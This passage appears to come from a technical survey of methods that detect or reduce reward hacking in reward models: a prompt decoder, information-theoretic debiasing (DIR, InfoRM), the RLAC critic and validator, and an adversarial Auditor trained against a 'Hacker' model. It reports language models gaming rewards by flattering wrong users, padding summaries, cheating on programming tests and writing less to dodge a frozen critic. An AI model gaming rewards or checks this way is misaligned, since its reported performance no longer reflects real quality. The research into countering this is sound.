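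Their decoder predicts the prompt's embedding, a vector taken from inside the language model Llama 3 8B. Its input is a list of the response's most active features according to a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal vectors down into separate features. The error is the squared distance between prediction and target:

s(x, y) = ‖ decoder(y) − embedding(x) ‖²

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from other language models. The responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so training should favor features related to the intent.

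They then froze the decoder and trained the reward model with the loss

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )

The plus sign favors a smaller error, though it may seem to do the opposite. When the chosen response has the smaller error, the error term is negative, so the reward model must learn a wider reward gap to compensate. In the ideal case, the final reward equals the ordinary reward minus k times the error. The reward model learns this adjustment, so it doesn't need the decoder afterwards.

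Refusals are a problem for this method because a good refusal may contain little about the harmful request it declines. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the error term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold. For their larger model, k is 64,000 and the threshold is 0.005. If both numbers use the same units, the error term adds about 320 to the expression inside σ for a pair just below the threshold, so the model learns practically nothing from that pair, while a pair just above the threshold has its usual effect. The method may therefore work partly by filtering the training data, like the method of Mao and colleagues.

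In one test, a language model rewrote each of 300 responses to be either longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower for the original 87.7% of the time. When the decoder was trained on one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and quadrupling the number of prompts instead of adding responses per prompt raised it only to 83.3%. But the decoder identified the response that people preferred only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds information missing from human labels. It also means that the error is little help in judging which of two ordinary responses is better.

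The results on RewardBench depend on the size of the reward model:

| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | With the decoder's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 72.46% | 75.51% | 74.54% |
| 9 billion parameters | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

The larger model's gain came mostly from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 82.88% to 89.87%. Accuracy fell between one and two points on ordinary chat and on safety. These figures are for the best-performing value of k.

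Another test checks more directly whether the reward model uses the prompt. Lu and colleagues made two longer versions of responses, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted away from the question. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time, while the new model did so 64.2% of the time. Using the new model to pick the best of eight responses helped only slightly, raising the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, from 48.31% to 49.94%.

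### Removing biases that researchers can name

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published in December of that year, target particular biases, such as length, flattery and formatting. Their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models (DIR), aims to maximize

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; bias)

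As before, I is mutual information, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The bias is a label such as "the chosen response is longer". Ordinary reward-model training already increases a lower bound on the first term. For the second, Li and colleagues use a small classifier in a training loop:

1. The reward model reads the prompt with each response and produces an internal vector for each.
2. The classifier receives the difference between the two vectors, predicts the bias label and updates its parameters to predict better.
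3. The reward model updates its own parameters to rank the responses correctly while making the bias label harder to predict.

The third step compares the log-probability that the classifier gives to a pair's own bias label with the average it gives to labels from the whole batch. If the vectors contain no information about the bias, the two are equal on average and the penalty disappears.

This resembles Belinkov and colleagues' adversarial training, except that the classifier here predicts a named bias. Another classifier might still find the bias in the vectors, so measurements of the rewards themselves are stronger evidence.

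In those measurements, the correlation between reward and response length fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary reward model had learned to favor length even though the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). Language models trained with the corrected reward wrote shorter answers and averaged 66.20% across nine benchmarks, compared with 63.92% for the best competing method.

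The change was much larger for formatting. An ordinary reward model trained on data with a few deliberately misleading examples preferred text in bold 89.0% of the time and text in lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these shares to 51.2% and 52.0%.

To test for flattery, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to one response in 40% of training pairs, usually the preferred one. They then added it to the worse response in test pairs. The ordinary reward model still chose the better response 82.6% of the time, and DIR raised this to 88.6%. DIR reached only 84.4% when they corrected for length and flattery together, so correcting one bias can weaken the correction of another.

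A strong correction can also remove useful information. Increasing λ from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in a benchmark from 47.88% to 64.41%, but reduced it on the easiest from 88.93% to 74.85%. Length and style sometimes genuinely indicate quality, just as general wording can genuinely indicate forward entailment in ERAP.

DIR can only target biases that someone has already identified. For example, a researcher would have to notice ERAP's overuse of "desert" before training a classifier to detect it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes InfoRM, which doesn't require biases to be identified in advance. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation so that mainly information useful for predicting human preferences remains. Responses that exploit the reward then tend to lie far from ordinary ones in the compressed space,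 which helps to detect them. But as Li and colleagues point out, compression doesn't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. If people often prefer longer responses, information about length may remain because it helps predict their choices.

### A critic that names a likely fault

A reward model gives the whole response one score, which may hide a specific error. *RLAC* (2025) replaces that score with a search for errors. Its critic is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. A separate validator then checks whether the critic is right.

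The generator and the critic learn together:

1. The generator writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The critic names a likely fault in each response.
3. The validator checks it. For a biography, it compares the claim with Wikipedia, and for a program, it runs a test.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models update their parameters to make their successful outputs more probable than their unsuccessful ones.

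With an ideal critic, the generator's reward would be

min over criteria c of R(x, y, c)

where R is 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. One real fault therefore reduces the reward to 0, however good the rest of the response is.

The main experiment used eight-sentence biographies, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every claim.

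| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | External checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 65.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.33 | 3.03 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The gain in accuracy over FactTune-FS is small, but *RLAC* needed only about a sixth as many checks. In a programming experiment, it scored slightly higher on average than a method that used every available test (56.6 against 55.9), and it ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Much of this reduction came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but the number of tests per problem also fell, from roughly 357 to 96.

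The researchers also tried a critic that didn't learn during training. With this frozen critic, 82.5% of a smaller generator's claims were correct, compared with 81.7% with the learning critic. But the generator achieved this by writing less, which is the deletion shortcut again. It made 17.77 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.58 with the learning critic and 19.62 before training.

The validator matters at least as much as the critic. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. A critic like this would therefore help ERAP only if something more reliable than the oracle could check the critic's objections.

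### An auditor that reads the reward model's internal state

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for exploits before training the final language model. They freeze a reward model and train two opposing models. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high rewards from the frozen model, and the Auditor is a small network trained to recognize responses that exploit it. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal vector for the prompt and response, not the text itself.

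The Auditor needs examples of both good and exploitative responses. For good ones, Beigi and colleagues use responses that people preferred and that also pass a check specific to the task. For exploitative ones, they select the Hacker's outputs by the score

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the output's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the output's internal vector differs from the rejected response's in the same direction as the preferred response's does. Suppose the rejected response has a reward of 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's output 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.1, the score is 1.8 and the output looks like an exploit. If C is 0.9, the score is only 0.2. One weakness is that an excellent but unusual response could also get a high score.

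The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a bonus for avoiding detection, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. After an initial phase, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading detection, much as Wu and colleagues' chord discriminator did. The Auditor also trains on earlier exploits that were hard to detect, so that it can still detect them later.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new language model with the reward

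R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. With γ at 1, an exploit with a reward of 4 and a probability of 0.1 earns 0.4, while an honest response with a reward of 2 and a probability of 0.9 earns 1.8. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards. A suspicious response with a reward of −2 would rise to −0.2.

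They tested the method on three tasks, each with a known exploit: agreeing with a user who is wrong, writing long summaries, and passing programming tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Wrongly agrees with user | Helpfulness | Summary length in tokens | Cheats on programming tests | Solves hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
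| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The third row helps isolate the Auditor's contribution because it uses outputs from the same Hacker to correct the reward model instead. The Auditor prevented more exploitation and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. But the language model still cheated on programming tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

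Freezing the Auditor is a risk because the generator in *RLAC* adapted to a frozen critic. Beigi and colleagues argue that training the Auditor against a Hacker that tries to avoid detection prepares it for the milder pressure of ordinary training. They also found that the Auditor could help suppress exploits in tasks it hadn't been trained on.

### What these methods can detect, and at what cost

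An output-only adversary can't detect missing content, such as the carriage in ERAP's example. All five methods use the prompt in some way, so they can detect more.

| Method | What it can detect that an output-only adversary can't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Whether a preference changes with the prompt | Scoring each pair of responses under many prompts |
| Prompt decoder | Missing content that makes the prompt harder to recover | 60,000 extra responses, then under an hour of decoder training on one GPU |
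| DIR | Whether a named bias is present in the reward model's internal vectors | A label for every bias, and 67 minutes of training instead of 50 |
| Critic and validator | A specific error in relation to the prompt | Training a second language model and running tens of thousands of checks |
| Auditor | A mismatch between prompt and response, if the reward model's internal vector reflects it | A separate round of reinforcement learning to train the Hacker and Auditor |

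A decoder used to recover the source from ERAP's output would probably have a larger error because the output leaves out the carriage. But it would also favor near-copies and penalize forward entailments that rightly leave something out. Nor would it measure whether the output is true. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the error they measure can be low for a response that is on topic but false.

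A critic could object more precisely that the carriage is missing, and an NLI classifier could then check that the source mentions a carriage and the output doesn't. The biography experiment in *RLAC* didn't test whether a critic can identify such omissions, because its validator checked only claims that appeared in the text. ERAP would also need a rule for how much a forward entailment may omit, which a critic can't supply by comparing the two sentences.

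None of these papers tests a hypothesis-only adversary directly. The critic and the Auditor use the prompt, DIR's classifier predicts a bias chosen in advance, and the prompt decoder's success counts in a response's favor. The decomposition by Mao and colleagues is closest to ERAP's subtraction, but they use it only to choose training data. A direct test would require training a second reward model on the same human choices with the prompts removed, continuing to update it on the generator's new responses, and subtracting its score from the reward.
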